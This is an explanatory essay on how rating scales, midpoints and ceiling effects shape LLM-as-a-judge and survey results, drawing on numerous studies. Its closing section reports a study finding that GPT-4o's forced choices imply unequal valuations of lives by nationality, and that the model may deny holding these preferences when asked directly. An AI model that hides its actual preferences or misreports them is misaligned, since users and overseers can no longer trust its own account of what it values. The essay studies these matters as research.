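*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the result for 0–20. In this study, 12 graduate students and six models graded the same 150 items on three scales, in tasks such as judging how similar two sentences are, how toxic a text is and how good a summary is. The researchers compared the average human grade with the average model grade using the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), which is 1 if the two averages match on every item and falls if one is consistently higher, even if both put the items in the same order. The ICC was 0.853 on 0–5, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100.

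Both results can be true because the studies measured different things. Suppose people grade three summaries 1, 2 and 3 out of 5, and a model grades them 3, 4 and 5. The model puts the summaries in the same order as people do, but each grade is two points too high. Dai and Wang measured how well ratings separate right answers from wrong ones, which a constant shift need not affect. Such a shift does reduce agreement with human grades, which is what Li and colleagues measured. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay grading, shows how far the two measures can diverge. How harshly each judge graded was the largest effect the audit measured, yet the judges' correlations all lay between 0.47 and 0.56.

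The two studies also varied different things. Dai and Wang allowed only whole numbers, while Li and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale, so a grader could give 4.5 out of 5 as easily as 90 out of 100. Li and colleagues therefore compared ranges, not numbers of points, and their result doesn't show that six whole-number points are enough.

The lead of the 0–5 scale is also small and varies by task. With 150 items, a rough 95% interval around 0.853 runs from 0.80 to 0.89, though the comparison between scales is somewhat more precise because they were tested on the same items. Agreement was highest on 0–100 for sentence similarity and on 0–10 for chatbot answers. Some of the variation may come from the people. For example, agreement among the six men was 0.90 on 0–5 and 0–100 but 0.84 on 0–10.

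*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) had ten models rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences on four scales, then converted all the ratings to a 1–7 scale. The average distance from the human rating was 0.44 points for the two finer scales (0–1 with decimals and 0–100) and 0.55 for the two scales with seven whole-number points (1–7 and −3 to 3). Rounding could explain much of that gap, because the human rating was an average over at least ten people. If that average was 4.5, a model limited to whole numbers would miss by at least half a point. For this kind of task, a seven-point scale adds little error.

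Research on people supports scales shorter than 0–20. In 2000, the psychologists Carolyn Preston and Andrew Colman had 149 people rate a shop or restaurant on scales with 2 to 11 points and on one with 101. Scales with two, three or four points did worst on several measures of reliability and validity, and results improved up to about seven points. With more than ten points, people's answers tended to be less consistent when they repeated the questionnaire. Dai and Wang summarise such research as favouring five to seven points, but they suggest that effort and fatigue limit people, while the frequency of number tokens shapes a model's ratings. The human studies are also a weak guide because satisfaction with a restaurant has no correct answer, so they could not test whether more points help separate right judgments from wrong ones.

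### When most ratings are at the top

Once a rating reaches the top of a scale, it can't go any higher, even if the judge's belief grows stronger. This *ceiling effect* is common with LLM judges. When Kim and colleagues had GPT-5-mini grade 2,284 answers from 0 to 5, it gave 79% of them the maximum. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* also found that judges' scores cluster near the top and often tie.

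Ceiling effects can make a model look biased when it isn't. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model becomes more confident in a claim when the prompt adds that a professor believes it. The model starts out 97% sure of its verdicts on geography and 75% sure of those on medicine. The professor's opinion triples the odds in both subjects, which raises the model's confidence to 99% and 90%. If the model divides the range from 50% to 100% into seven equal parts, its ratings change like this:

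| Subject | Belief before | Belief after | Rating before | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 97% | 99% | 7 | 7 |
| Medicine | 75% | 90% | 4 | 6 |

The researcher would conclude that the model defers to professors on medicine but not on geography, although the opinion counted equally in both. Comparing the change in one group with the change in another is called *difference-in-differences*. Yamauchi (2020), in *Difference-in-Differences for Ordinal Outcomes*, points out that the usual form of this method doesn't suit ordinal scales because the difference between two ordinal outcomes isn't well defined. Unequal steps between ratings can distort the comparison even in the middle of the scale, and the ceiling adds to the distortion.

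The bottom of a scale can cause similar problems. *CoMPASS* (2026) used LLM judges to score how far chatbots encourage one-sided emotional attachment in their users, and compared each chatbot's score with its score in control conversations. One judge gave the control conversations an average of 0.29. A second judge rarely gave a 0 and averaged 1.21, which left a smaller difference to detect. Of the 24 preregistered tests in one group, 22 were statistically significant with the first judge and 12 with the second. For Anthropic's Claude models, which had the lowest control scores, the second judge's scores reversed the direction of the effect. The two judges still ranked the chatbots almost identically (rank correlation 0.98), so the ranking was much more reliable than the size of the differences.

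Ratings that cluster on a few scores can also hide a bias. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested whether ten models graded their own texts more generously than other models' texts. The gaps for Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 were less than 0.1 points. But both models gave at least 81% of their ratings for every quality to two neighbouring scores, so they barely distinguished between any texts.

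## What a middle rating can mean

Near the top of a scale, different strengths of belief can end up with the same rating. In the middle of a two-sided scale, answers with the same rating can differ in kind. A model might give each of these five claims a 4 on the seven-point true–false scale, but for a different reason each time:

| Claim | Reason for a 4 | What would help the user |
|---|---|---|
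| "This fair coin will land heads." | The odds are even | Nothing, until the coin lands |
| "Rensis Likert's maternal grandmother was born between January and June." | The model doesn't know | More evidence, such as a birth record |
| "Crime in the town fell by 20% last year, thanks to the new mayor." (The figure is right, but the mayor took office in December.) | The claim is partly true | Splitting the claim in two |
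| "Rome is bigger than New York City." (Rome has the larger area but far fewer people.) | The question has no answer as it stands | Saying what "bigger" means |
| "Eating meat is wrong." | The model declines to take a side | No further fact; perhaps the arguments on each side |

The user's best next step depends on which reason applies, and the number alone doesn't show that. Suppose a user can bet on either of the first two claims, winning £100 if it is true and losing £100 if it is false. If each claim is as likely to be true as false, both bets are worth nothing on average. But if an archive sells the grandmother's birth record for £10, the user can buy it and bet only if it confirms the claim. That wins £100 half the time and costs £10 every time, for an average gain of £40. The user can't buy similar evidence about the coin, so that bet is still worth nothing on average.

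More evidence doesn't help with the claims about crime and Rome either, because a model that rates them 4 may already have all the relevant facts. These claims need a better question. A user may take a 4 on the moral claim to mean that the arguments are evenly balanced, when it is only a refusal to answer.

Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* that a middle category is no substitute for an option not to answer. They had versions of ChatGPT 3.5 and Llama 3.2 respond freely to 105 political statements. Another model then sorted the responses into four levels of agreement or "prefer not to answer", so that the researchers could analyse refusals separately from opinions. The standard versions often avoided taking a position, which a scale with a neutral midpoint could have recorded as a moderate view.

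Survey researchers have met the same problem with people. They have called the middle of the scale a "dumping ground" for indifferent, unsure, ambivalent and other responses, according to *I have to pick a percentage now*, an interview study of how people choose such answers. According to *Mismatching middle options* (Höhne and Krebs, 2020), the ambiguity mainly affects two-sided scales. The midpoint of a one-sided scale usually means a moderate amount, although on a certainty scale that could be 50% or 75%, depending on whether the scale starts at 0% or 50%.

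### "Fifty-fifty" and not knowing

People often answer "50%" when they have no idea. By the late 1990s, several surveys about the probability of fairly unlikely events, such as dying of breast cancer, had produced suspiciously many answers of 50. In two studies, Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999, *Fifty-fifty=50%?*) found that this excess disappeared when people chose from a scale with explicit options instead of supplying their own number. When interviewees thought aloud while answering the open question, they commonly used "fifty-fifty" to express uncertainty rather than a numerical probability.

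*Measuring risk perceptions* (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2012) asked 1,020 people to estimate their chance of living or dying within ten years, then asked whether the number was a good estimate or they didn't know the chances. Answers of 50% were more likely than other numbers to come with a "don't know". The "don't know" estimates were also less informative, because they correlated more weakly with people's age, illnesses and visits to specialists.

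*Measuring Subjective Probabilities* (2018), a much larger study by the same researchers, suggests that the scale's format matters less than the 1999 result implied. In it, 5,366 Dutch adults answered 18 probability questions, mostly about health, either by typing a number or by clicking on a line from 0% to 100%. The share of answers at exactly 50% was 10 percentage points lower with the line. But the computer recorded clicks to two decimal places, so someone aiming for 50 could easily land on 50.3. After rounding to whole numbers, the difference was only 4 points, and some of that may still come from people who aimed for 50 and landed on 49 or 51.

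Changing the format also can't supply knowledge that people lack. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is "Fifty-Fifty"?*, compared answers to the same questions asked in open form and with a printed scale. The results suggest that people who would have said "fifty-fifty" to an open question pick numbers from anywhere on a printed scale, so their lack of knowledge is harder to spot.

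Survey answers of 50% are often uninformative, but so are some other answers. Gouret (2015), in *What can we learn from the fifties?*, used an American survey in which respondents gave the lowest and highest value a $1,000 investment might have in a year, and then the chance that it would exceed certain amounts. Someone who gives $600 as the lowest value and then a 50% chance of ending up above $500 has contradicted the first answer. By this test, at least 65% of the 50s contained no information. These made up at most 70% of all the uninformative answers, and most of the rest were other multiples of five or ten. In 2008, the US Health and Retirement Study, a survey of older Americans, tried a follow-up question on whether people thought the two outcomes were equally likely or were just unsure. Only those who had answered 50% got this question, so it would have missed the other uninformative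 answers.

Rounding, as when someone who believes 45% says 50, is a rival explanation for the pile of 50s. Kleinjans and van Soest (2010), in *Nonresponse and Focal Point Answers to Subjective Probability Questions*, fitted a statistical model to answers from the Health and Retirement Study and concluded that rounding could explain almost all the 50s on three of the four questions they examined. They inferred this from patterns in the answers, whereas the 2012 study relied on people's own explanations, which may be inaccurate. Both accounts could be partly right, because someone with only a vague idea of the chances is likely to round more coarsely.

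### What people meant by "neither"

Verbal scales have the same problem. *Middle alternatives revisited* (Sturgis, Roberts and Smith, 2014) reports on face-to-face interviews with 3,113 people in Britain. Each person answered one of three questions, all of which had five options and a middle option of the form "neither satisfied nor dissatisfied". Anyone who chose the middle option then had to say whether they had no opinion or an opinion "right in the middle". People who rejected both descriptions explained their answer in their own words, and coders sorted the explanations.

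| Question | Chose "neither" | Of these, no opinion | Of these, neutral opinion | Of these, unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the European Commission | 30% | 79% | 18% | 3% |
| Importance of Britain leading in nanotechnology | 12% | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Whether the advantages of genetically modified food outweigh its dangers | 27% | 69% | 26% | 5% |

Only about 2% to 7% of everyone interviewed therefore held a neutral opinion. The researchers chose issues that few people think about, so the share with no opinion would probably be smaller on familiar subjects.

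When the researchers treated these answers as neutral, men appeared significantly more satisfied with the Commission than women. After they moved the hidden "don't knows" out of the middle, the difference shrank and was no longer significant, partly because fewer answers remained.

The original scale had no printed "don't know" option, which might explain why so many people chose "neither". The researchers repeated two of the questions with 2,084 new people and showed the option to half of them. The option made little difference. On the Commission question, 24% chose "neither" with the option and 25% without it, and on genetically modified food, 25% did with it and 28% without it. In every group, at least two thirds of those who chose "neither" still turned out to have no opinion.

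The researchers think people choose "neither" to avoid admitting ignorance. Among people in the first survey who had no opinion on the Commission, 46% of those who chose "neither" said they were fairly or very interested in politics, compared with 30% of those who said "don't know". This fits the idea that people who feel they ought to have an opinion are more embarrassed to lack one, but the study did not measure embarrassment. Language models may choose the middle for different reasons, so these percentages can't be applied to AI ratings.

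### Should a scale have a midpoint?

Since at least the 1940s, survey researchers have experimented with leaving out the midpoint, which gives the scale an even number of points. One argument for this is that the midpoint groups together answers that mean different things. Another is that it lets people avoid effort. In 1991 the psychologist Jon Krosnick used the word *satisficing* for giving an answer that is merely good enough, as when someone who leans one way chooses the middle to avoid working out a more exact answer. Without a midpoint, that person would have to show which way they lean.

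In a 2009 study, Neil Malhotra, Krosnick and Randall Thomas asked people who had chosen the midpoint which way they leaned. Using these extra answers did not make the ratings more valid, and treating people who leaned as if they held mild opinions made the ratings less valid. The researchers concluded that these people belonged at the midpoint. But Sturgis and colleagues point out that the study did not separate people with a neutral opinion from people with none.

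Removing the midpoint also doesn't inform the respondents who would have chosen it because they didn't know. *We're only in it for the knowledge?* describes a survey of environmental health experts that left out an "I don't know" option, partly to get more answers. One expert reported ticking "low" when they didn't know, and readers of the results couldn't have distinguished that rating from an informed one.

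The main argument for keeping a midpoint is that some beliefs are neutral. On a six-point scale from "certainly false" to "certainly true", a model rating the claim that a fair coin will land heads has to answer 3 or 4, which reports a lean it doesn't have. Defenders of even scales can reply that these false leans cancel out over many answers. In experiments Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser published in 1981, leaving out the middle option had little effect on the balance between the other answers. That may be enough for a pollster who needs only the totals, but a user reading a single rating still sees the false lean.

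When unsure people have to pick a side, their false leans may not cancel out either. *First COVID-19 Booster Dose in the General Population* pooled surveys about willingness to get a booster. On average, 70% of people were willing in surveys with an "unsure" option and 83% in surveys without one, while 16% to 17% refused in both. If the missing option caused the difference, nearly all the unsure people said they were willing. But these were separate surveys of different people, so something else could have caused the difference.

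Leaving out a neutral option can also distort the answers of people with mixed feelings. In 2002 the consumer researchers Stephen Nowlis, Barbara Kahn and Ravi Dhar found that people who saw both good and bad in a product tended to judge it by the feature they considered most important when they had no neutral option, which changed the products they preferred. Similarly, a judge who has to pick a side on the half-true claim about crime might rate only the correct figure or only the false explanation, and the rating wouldn't show which.

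Research on how consistently people answer doesn't settle the argument. The sociologist Duane Alwin found that three-point scales were less reliable than two-point ones, which he blamed on the ambiguous midpoint. But five-point scales were about as reliable as four-point ones. Seven-point scales were the least reliable, which differs from Preston and Colman's results for ratings of shops and restaurants.

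A midpoint is easier to justify if its label has only one meaning. "Equally likely to be true or false" describes the coin, while "neutral" could fit all five claims in the first table. Labels for ignorance should also be unambiguous. In a study of Italian expressions of belief and knowledge, 48% of participants thought a speaker who says "I do not know whether" is expressing uncertainty, and 51% thought the speaker is expressing a lack of knowledge.

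When people gave a middle answer, a follow-up question distinguished its possible meanings better than an extra option did. With a model, a follow-up takes one more request. Gouret's results are a reason to ask the follow-up question about some of the other ratings too. Experiments that add or remove a neutral option for models have to be considered separately, because models may not react as people do.

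### Asking how likely and how well founded

The IPCC and US intelligence analysts separate even odds from ignorance by assessing both how likely a claim is and how good the evidence behind that estimate is. The coin then gets "50%, well founded" and the grandmother's birthday "50%, poorly founded". The two-step format from the first section does not separate the two cases, because a consistent judge would give both claims the lowest certainty.

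An estimate based on little evidence should change more when new evidence arrives. Suppose one coin has landed heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses. Nobody has tossed a second coin, which may be bent, and every possible chance of heads from 0% to 100% is equally plausible. The chance of heads on the next toss is 50% for both. If all chances of heads were equally plausible before the first toss, a standard formula gives the chance of heads after h heads in n tosses:

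chance of heads = (h + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

Now each coin lands heads in 8 of 10 further tosses. The estimate for the first coin rises to 509/1,012, or 50.3%, and the estimate for the second rises to 9/12, or 75%. Someone who had seen only "50%" for both coins could not have known that the same new evidence would change the second estimate so much more than the first.

The two questions don't help with the other three claims. A model that has all the facts about crime in the town might answer "50%, well founded", as it would for the coin. Experts who write climate or intelligence reports can reword a muddled claim before they rate it, but a chatbot's user may type anything. The prompt therefore needs to let the model label a claim partly true or unclear, or decline to take a position, before asking how likely the claim is. The "Mixed" verdict in the Lenz fact-checking test did this for partly true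 claims.

The two answers may also be hard to keep separate. Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen (2016) found that people give probabilities closer to 0 or 1 for events they see as knowable in principle than for events they see as random. So the kind of uncertainty affects both the likelihood people give and their judgment of how well founded it is. The second question can also create a new ambiguous midpoint, because "medium" might mean that the evidence is moderately good or that the rater can't tell how good it is.

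The second answer is harder to test than the first. A calibration test can check the likelihoods, but not whether the model was right to call some of them well founded. To check that, a researcher could give the model more evidence about each claim and measure how far its estimates move. If the labels are informative, new evidence of similar strength should move the poorly founded estimates further, as it did with the untossed coin.

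## When models crowd the middle and when they avoid it

Language models give most cases a rating near the middle of the scale in some tasks and hardly use the middle in others. *Central tendency* is a rater's habit of giving ratings nearer the middle than the cases warrant. Many middle ratings don't prove this habit, because a cautious rater with poor evidence should also stay near the middle. The evidence for crowding in the middle comes mostly from ratings of quality, such as essay grades. Confidence ratings crowd near the top of the scale instead.

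### Company chiefs, clocks and videos

In *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, Rilke and Sliwka (2026) asked GPT-5-mini to rate the 2024 performance of S&P 500 chief executives, giving it only each executive's name and company. On a scale from 1 ("unsatisfactory") to 5 ("outstanding"), about 60% got a 3 ("meets expectations"). The researchers then defined the grades by rank, with a 5 for the best 20% of these executives, a 4 for the next 20%, and so on. GPT-5-mini gave a 1 to only about 0.2% of them (one person) and a 2 to 3.4%. When it rated five executives in one request, the share of 1s rose only to 0.8%.

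Besides crowding the middle, GPT-5-mini also graded too high. If it had followed the definitions, the average grade would have been 3. The average was 3.57 because the model avoided the low grades much more than the high ones. Researchers who study staff appraisals call this *leniency*, and human managers show it too.

The clock-drawing test screens people for cognitive impairment. The patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven, and a trained scorer rates it from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 and three other models 597 drawings, about 100 for each human score. GPT-5 came within one point of the human score 92% of the time, but it often scored the worst and best drawings one point too close to the middle. Of the 97 drawings with a human score of 0, it gave 57 a 1. Of the 100 with a human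 score of 5, it gave 60 a 4 and only 22 a 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 5 to three of those 100.

Zhang and colleagues tested two possible explanations. The first was that GPT-5 lacked a reference for what each score looks like. Giving it thirty scored drawings, five per score, raised its accuracy on the true 5s from 22% to 52%, but on the true 0s only from 35% to 41%. The second was that medical language made its scoring cautious. When the prompt instead presented the task as a check of image quality, accuracy on the true 5s fell to 5%, and the average error grew from 0.67 to 0.82 points. GPT-5 made the same kind of errors on a separate set of 386 drawings from Thailand.

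*Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (Shrestha, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that failed in different ways on the same task. In the study, 673 American adults each watched two short Instagram videos and rated them on 17 seven-point scales, such as "boring" to "exciting". Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Omni then predicted each person's ratings from the same videos and a profile that included the person's age, gender and income. The researchers averaged the 17 ratings into one score.

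Qwen's scores crowded the middle of the scale, with a standard deviation of 0.82 compared with 1.43 for the human scores. Gemini's main error was rating too low, averaging 2.66 where people averaged 3.51. This downward shift remained when the researchers swapped the two ends of each scale, so a preference for small numbers doesn't fully explain it. Telling the models to reason step by step reduced the crowding but lowered both models' ratings further.

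### When crowding is correct

A rater who knows little about a case should estimate something close to the average. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, use a standard formula for how close:

estimate = w × evidence + (1 − w) × average

w = precision of evidence ÷ (precision of evidence + precision of average)

Precision is 1 divided by the variance. The evidence is precise if its errors are small, and the average is precise if the cases differ little from one another.

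Suppose pupils' true marks average 500 with a standard deviation of 100, and an examiner judges each pupil from a short interview whose errors have a standard deviation of 133. The formula gives w = 0.36. A pupil who looks like a 700 in the interview should get an estimate of 572, because part of that impression is probably luck. The interview correlates at 0.6 with the true mark, and the estimates have a standard deviation of 60, which is 0.6 of the true spread. To get the smallest average squared error, any rater whose evidence correlates at 0.6 with the truth should give estimates with 0.6 of the true spread.

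Language models sometimes behave this way without being told to. When Llama 4 Maverick estimated the ratio between the lengths of two lines, its answers leaned towards the middle of the range, as people's do. Ma and colleagues compared nine models and found that the more accurate ones generally showed stronger signs of such weighting.

Sorting the pupils by their true marks makes the examiner's estimates look badly crowded toward the middle. Pupils who deserve 700 get an average estimate of 572, and pupils who deserve 300 get 428. Sorting by estimate removes this apparent crowding, because pupils with an estimate of 572 deserve 572 on average. Studies of crowding usually sort by the true values, which makes every imperfect rater look too cautious.

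A fairer test is to regress the truth on the rating, which means finding the straight line that best predicts the true value from the rating. The slope of that line is:

slope = correlation × (spread of truth ÷ spread of ratings)

For the examiner, the slope is 0.6 × (100 ÷ 60) = 1, so the spread is right. A slope above 1 means the ratings are too crowded and stretching them would reduce the error, while a slope below 1 means they are too spread out for how little the rater knows. Requiring a slope of 1 applies the idea of calibration to amounts instead of probabilities. Random errors in human scores don't bias the slope if they are unrelated to the model's ratings. The test assumes equal steps between points, and it can't detect ratings that are all too high or all too low, which requires a separate comparison of averages.

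### Applying the test

In essay grading, whether models seem to crowd the middle depends on the test used. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, had 18 open models grade 1,000 essays by American school students from 1 to 6. On average, the models gave 4.00 to essays that people had graded 6 and 2.15 to essays that people had graded 1. The median model's grades had only 0.62 of the spread of the human grades. But the models' grades typically correlated with the human ones at about 0.53, and at that correlation calibrated grades would have had an even narrower spread.

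A second task in Rilke and Sliwka's study allows a rough version of the test. GPT-5-mini wrote job applications at five assigned levels of quality, and a separate copy rated them without access to the levels. The slopes below use the assigned level as the true quality and combine applications rated singly with those rated in groups.

| Task | Correlation with truth | Spread of ratings ÷ true spread | Slope |
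|---|---|---|---|
| Essays, median of 18 models | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Videos, Qwen 3 Omni | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Videos, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.38 | at least 0.64 | at most 0.59 |
| Job applications, verbal grades | 0.89 | 0.82 | 1.08 |
| Job applications, grades by rank | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.88 |

The slope is above 1 only for the job applications with verbal grades, and only slightly. Qwen's predictions were spread far too widely, even though they looked the most crowded. They were so weakly related to individual people's ratings that their standard deviation should have been about 0.34, less than half of what it was. Stretching Qwen's scores to match the human spread would have made its predictions worse.

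The clearest case of correct crowding comes from the same GPT-5-mini that failed with the chief executives. Rilke and Sliwka took data from an earlier experiment in which online workers typed out the text in 100 hard-to-read images, ten to a page. GPT-5-mini learned how many images a worker had got right on one random page, along with the average (42.5%) and standard deviation (15.5 points) for all workers. It then estimated the worker's percentage over all ten pages. Its estimates followed this line almost exactly:

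estimate = 20.2 + 0.525 × percentage on the page

GPT-5-mini therefore estimated 62% for a worker who scored 8 out of 10 on the page and 25% for a worker who scored 1 out of 10. It was right to shrink the differences by about half, because one page is a small sample, and its estimates closely matched the best prediction from the workers' real results. Human supervisors with the same information shrank the differences by a similar amount on average, but they varied widely. They also added about 10 points when they knew the rating would set the worker's bonus, whereas GPT-5-mini's ratings barely changed.

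Weak evidence can't fully explain the grades for chief executives. If GPT-5-mini's knowledge of them correlated at 0.6 with their performance and both followed bell curves, a rater minimising squared error would give the lowest grade to only about 2% of them. But it would also give the highest grade to about 2%, and the average would stay at 3 instead of rising to 3.57. The prompt also asked which fifth each executive belonged to, and a rater who always named the likeliest fifth would have given the lowest grade to about 26%.

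GPT-5's scores for the clock drawings suggest different problems at the two ends of the scale. At the top, it could barely tell 4s from 5s, since it gave a 5 to 26% of the true 4s and 22% of the true 5s. This explanation fits the scores better than the one from Zhang and colleagues, who argue that GPT-5 could distinguish the drawings well enough but had a scoring habit, because it gave a 5 to 26 drawings that deserved a 4. A habit is more plausible at the bottom, where GPT-5 gave a 0 to 34 of the true 0s and to only two of the true 1s. It could therefore recognise many of the worst drawings and could probably have used 0 more freely.

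The balanced sample may also exaggerate the reluctance to give 0s. Zhang and colleagues used all 97 drawings with a score of 0 from a test set of roughly 12,700. A scorer who expects such drawings to be rare is right about patients in general, but will seem too cautious in this sample, where one drawing in six deserves a 0.

Not every user wants to minimise squared error. A clinic that screens for severe impairment may lose more from one missed 0 than from several false alarms. A researcher who uses models in place of survey respondents wants the answers to vary as much as people's do. Qwen's spread was too narrow for that purpose, even though it was too wide for predicting individual ratings.

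### Models that rarely choose "Mixed"

Models tend to avoid the midpoint when fact-checking. In the August 2026 test by Lenz Research, all five models, each with web search, returned a usable verdict on 997 claims. The share they labeled "Mixed", the midpoint of the five-point scale, ranged from 3% for Grok 4.5 to 12% for Sonar Deep Research.

The study's first author is the fact-checking company's chief executive, and Lenz had no correct answers to compare the verdicts with. The study therefore can't show whether 3% or 12% is closer to the right share, and the slope test doesn't apply. A low share isn't surprising in itself. Lenz reworded users' claims to remove ambiguous phrasing before the models saw them, which probably removed some cases for the midpoint. "Mostly True" and "Mostly False" also took in many partly true claims and together made up 29% of all verdicts. (An earlier version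 of the study used four labels and had no "Mixed", so it offers no comparison.)

The confidence ratings help to show what the models meant by "Mixed". This table counts every verdict from all five models:

| Verdict | Number | Confidence 9–10 | Confidence 7–8 | Confidence 1–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 2,433 | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| Mostly True | 941 | 49% | 45% | 6% |
| Mixed | 306 | 46% | 42% | 12% |
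| Mostly False | 517 | 55% | 38% | 6% |
| False | 788 | 84% | 14% | 2% |

Of the "Mixed" verdicts, 46% came with a confidence of 9 or 10. "Mixed" was therefore often a firm judgment that a claim was partly true, as the prompt had defined it. Converting "Mixed" to a 50% chance of truth would misrepresent most of these answers as doubt.

The models were still less confident in the midpoint, "Mixed", than in "True" or "False". Partly true claims may be harder to judge, and when it is unclear how much of a claim is wrong, the labels on either side of "Mixed" could also fit. The models also rarely agreed on "Mixed", which all five chose for only 2 of the 30 claims where at least three did. Where at least three chose "True", all five did so 54% of the time.

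Confidence varied more from model to model than the verdicts did. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated its confidence at 10 for 69% of claims, and Claude Fable 5 did so for 18%. Lenz Research measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if raters agree perfectly and 0 if they agree no more than by chance. Alpha was 0.77 for verdicts and 0.44 for confidence. Part of that gap may be statistical, because alpha tends to be lower when nearly all ratings are on two or three neighbouring points. But on 21% of claims, the highest and lowest confidence ratings were at least three points apart, so a 9 from one model can't be treated as equivalent to a 9 from another.

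A few of those gaps may come from a misread scale. Gemini gave 24 ratings of 1, none from 2 to 7, and 973 of 8 or more. All 24 ratings of 1 accompanied a verdict of "True" or "False", the two verdicts that usually get the highest confidence ratings from models, so the 1s may have stood for 100%.

Confidence did at least track agreement between models. On the 451 claims where all five models rated their confidence at 9 or 10, two verdicts were two or more labels apart 3% of the time, compared with 54% on the 149 claims where at least one model gave a 6 or lower. This pattern could help a user choose which claims to check, but it isn't evidence of accuracy, since models can agree and all be wrong.

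### Questions without an agreed answer

A model may stay neutral when a user asks it a question but abandon that neutrality when it judges other people's answers. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) examined this with about 900 questions on which people disagree, from moral dilemmas to unsolved scientific questions such as "Are there parallel universes?" It tested five models, all now superseded, in several roles.

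When answering directly, a model could choose either side or a neutral answer. As a judge of pairs, it read two short texts arguing for opposite sides, written by another copy of itself, and picked the better one or declared a tie. As a judge of single texts, it scored each text from 1 to 10, and equal scores counted as neutral. In the debate role, it judged a three-round debate between two copies of itself. The table gives the share of neutral results, averaged over the benchmark's ten question sets.

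| Model | Direct answer | Judging pairs | Judging single texts | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% | 11% | 33% | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 61% | 6% | 61% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61% | under 1% | 38% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | under 1% | 29% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 88% | 13% | 33% | 38% |

Every model took sides far more often when judging pairs of texts than when answering directly. But the prompt told the judges to consider qualities such as helpfulness, depth and detail, so a judge could prefer one essay on parallel universes to another without taking a position on whether parallel universes exist.

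A further check by Radharapu and colleagues supports this reading. When they replaced the texts with one-word answers such as "yes" and "no", GPT-4o's ties on questions of personal taste rose from 22% to 99%. The ties increased because GPT-4o gave both answers very low scores for being so short, not because it had become more open to different tastes.

Equal scores for single texts are no better a measure of neutrality. The judges gave most texts high scores, and the scores for the two sides typically differed by about one point, so chance could explain many of the ties. Claude 3.5 Haiku's 61% could therefore reflect crowding near the top of the scale as much as a balanced view.

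### What might cause the two patterns

Missing information explains part of the crowding. The models' essay grades, for example, seem not to reflect something that affects human grades. Human grades had a correlation of 0.73 with essay length, compared with 0.42 for the median model's grades. The models overrated short essays and underrated long ones, which pulled the grades at both ends towards the middle.

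Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026), in *The signal is the ceiling*, found a similar limit when GPT models predicted baseball fans' ratings of a game, from 0 to 10, using only the fans' written comments. A more detailed prompt raised the share of GPT-4.1's predictions within one point of the real rating from 67% to 69%. The type of comment mattered much more. With the three better combinations of prompt and model, 83% to 86% of predictions were within one point for clearly positive comments, compared with 42% to 44% for comments that described problems. A fan who complains about the queues may still have loved the game, and no prompt can recover that if the fan didn't write it. The researchers work for Dimension Labs, whose software produced the predictions.

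Vague labels add to the crowding. In the typing task, GPT-5-mini had the average and spread of all workers' results, yet it gave 56.5% of workers the middle grade when the labels were verbal. The crowding disappeared when the grades stood for fifths of the workforce. The label "meets expectations" doesn't specify how far above average a worker must be to exceed them. Defining grades by rank also worked for job applications in groups of five, with each grade going to about 20% of applications. It failed for the chief executives, perhaps because the model had so little information to rank them by.

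Two proposed causes concern training. Rilke and Sliwka suggest that models pick up leniency from human writing, which seldom judges business leaders harshly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on people's preferences passes on the human dislike of extreme ratings. Neither team tested its idea, for instance by comparing a model before and after preference training. General leniency also fits poorly with the other results, since 12 of the 18 essay graders on average gave lower grades than people did, and Gemini rated the videos too low. Leniency is a more convincing explanation for the ratings of chief executives, where GPT-5-mini avoided only one end of the scale.

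The tasks themselves provide simpler explanations for why models avoided the middle. Lenz's prompt offered two other labels for partly true claims, and the no-consensus prompt asked judges which text was better. Even in direct answers, GPT-4o took sides more often when the researchers didn't offer a neutral answer.

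## What happens when a neutral option is added or removed

Researchers disagree about what a model's answers mean when it has no neutral option. One team made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that it valued some nationalities far above others. When another team let it answer "No preference", it chose that answer every time.

### The dispute over GPT-4o

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have consistent preferences. They described two outcomes, asked the model which one it would prefer, and told it to reply with only "A" or "B". They asked each question ten times with the outcomes in each order to get the probability that the model prefers one outcome to the other.

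From these probabilities they estimated a *utility* for each outcome, a number that is higher the more the model prefers it. In their statistical model, an outcome's utility varies from answer to answer around a mean μ, with variance σ²:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²))

The function Φ turns a position on the standard bell curve into a probability, so two outcomes with equal means give 50%. To compare nationalities, the researchers varied the number of lives, N, and fitted a curve for each country:

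utility = a × ln(N) + b

An exchange rate is the number of lives in one country that has the same utility as one life in another. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives equalled one Japanese life. The researchers called such results morally concerning and noted that the same model may deny having these preferences if someone asks it outright.

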